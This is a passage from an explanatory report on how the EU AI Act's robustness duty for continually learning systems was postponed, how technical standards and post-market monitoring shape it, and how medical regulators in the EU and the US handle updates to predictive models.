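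As of late 2026, regulators can't enforce this duty. It was due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. In general, a system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a hiring tool released in early 2027 could remain exempt for years.

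The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards may determine how much Article 15 achieves. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators will presume a company has complied with the Act if it follows the standards. A standard that required a comparison group would change practice much more than one that required only regular accuracy checks.

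The duty also leaves a large gap because it covers only systems that continue to learn, and the original radiotherapy model caused harm without learning anything after deployment. It is unclear whether a model that its developer refits once a year counts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of the changes in data that can make a model less robust. On that reading, Article 15's general requirement of resilience against errors might extend to fixed models. But a company would probably look for a drop in performance, which a self-fulfilling model may not show.

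The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that developers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans. They are therefore free to include a comparison group, but the change doesn't encourage them to.

Medical regulators have focused on how developers may update a model. Liley and colleagues wrote that European rules treated an updated risk score as a new product, so developers had to test it again. Retesting is expensive, but it could expose the effects of naive updating. The American proposal allowed updates without a new approval as long as the developer monitored performance, and they considered it potentially "seriously flawed". The difference has since narrowed, because the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also exempts changes that a developer planned and had assessed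 in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets developers describe future updates and monitoring when they first apply for approval. Such a plan could specify a holdout set for each update, or a trial in which only some doctors get the new version. But guidance from both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency focuses on predictive performance, so developers would have to add such a comparison voluntarily.
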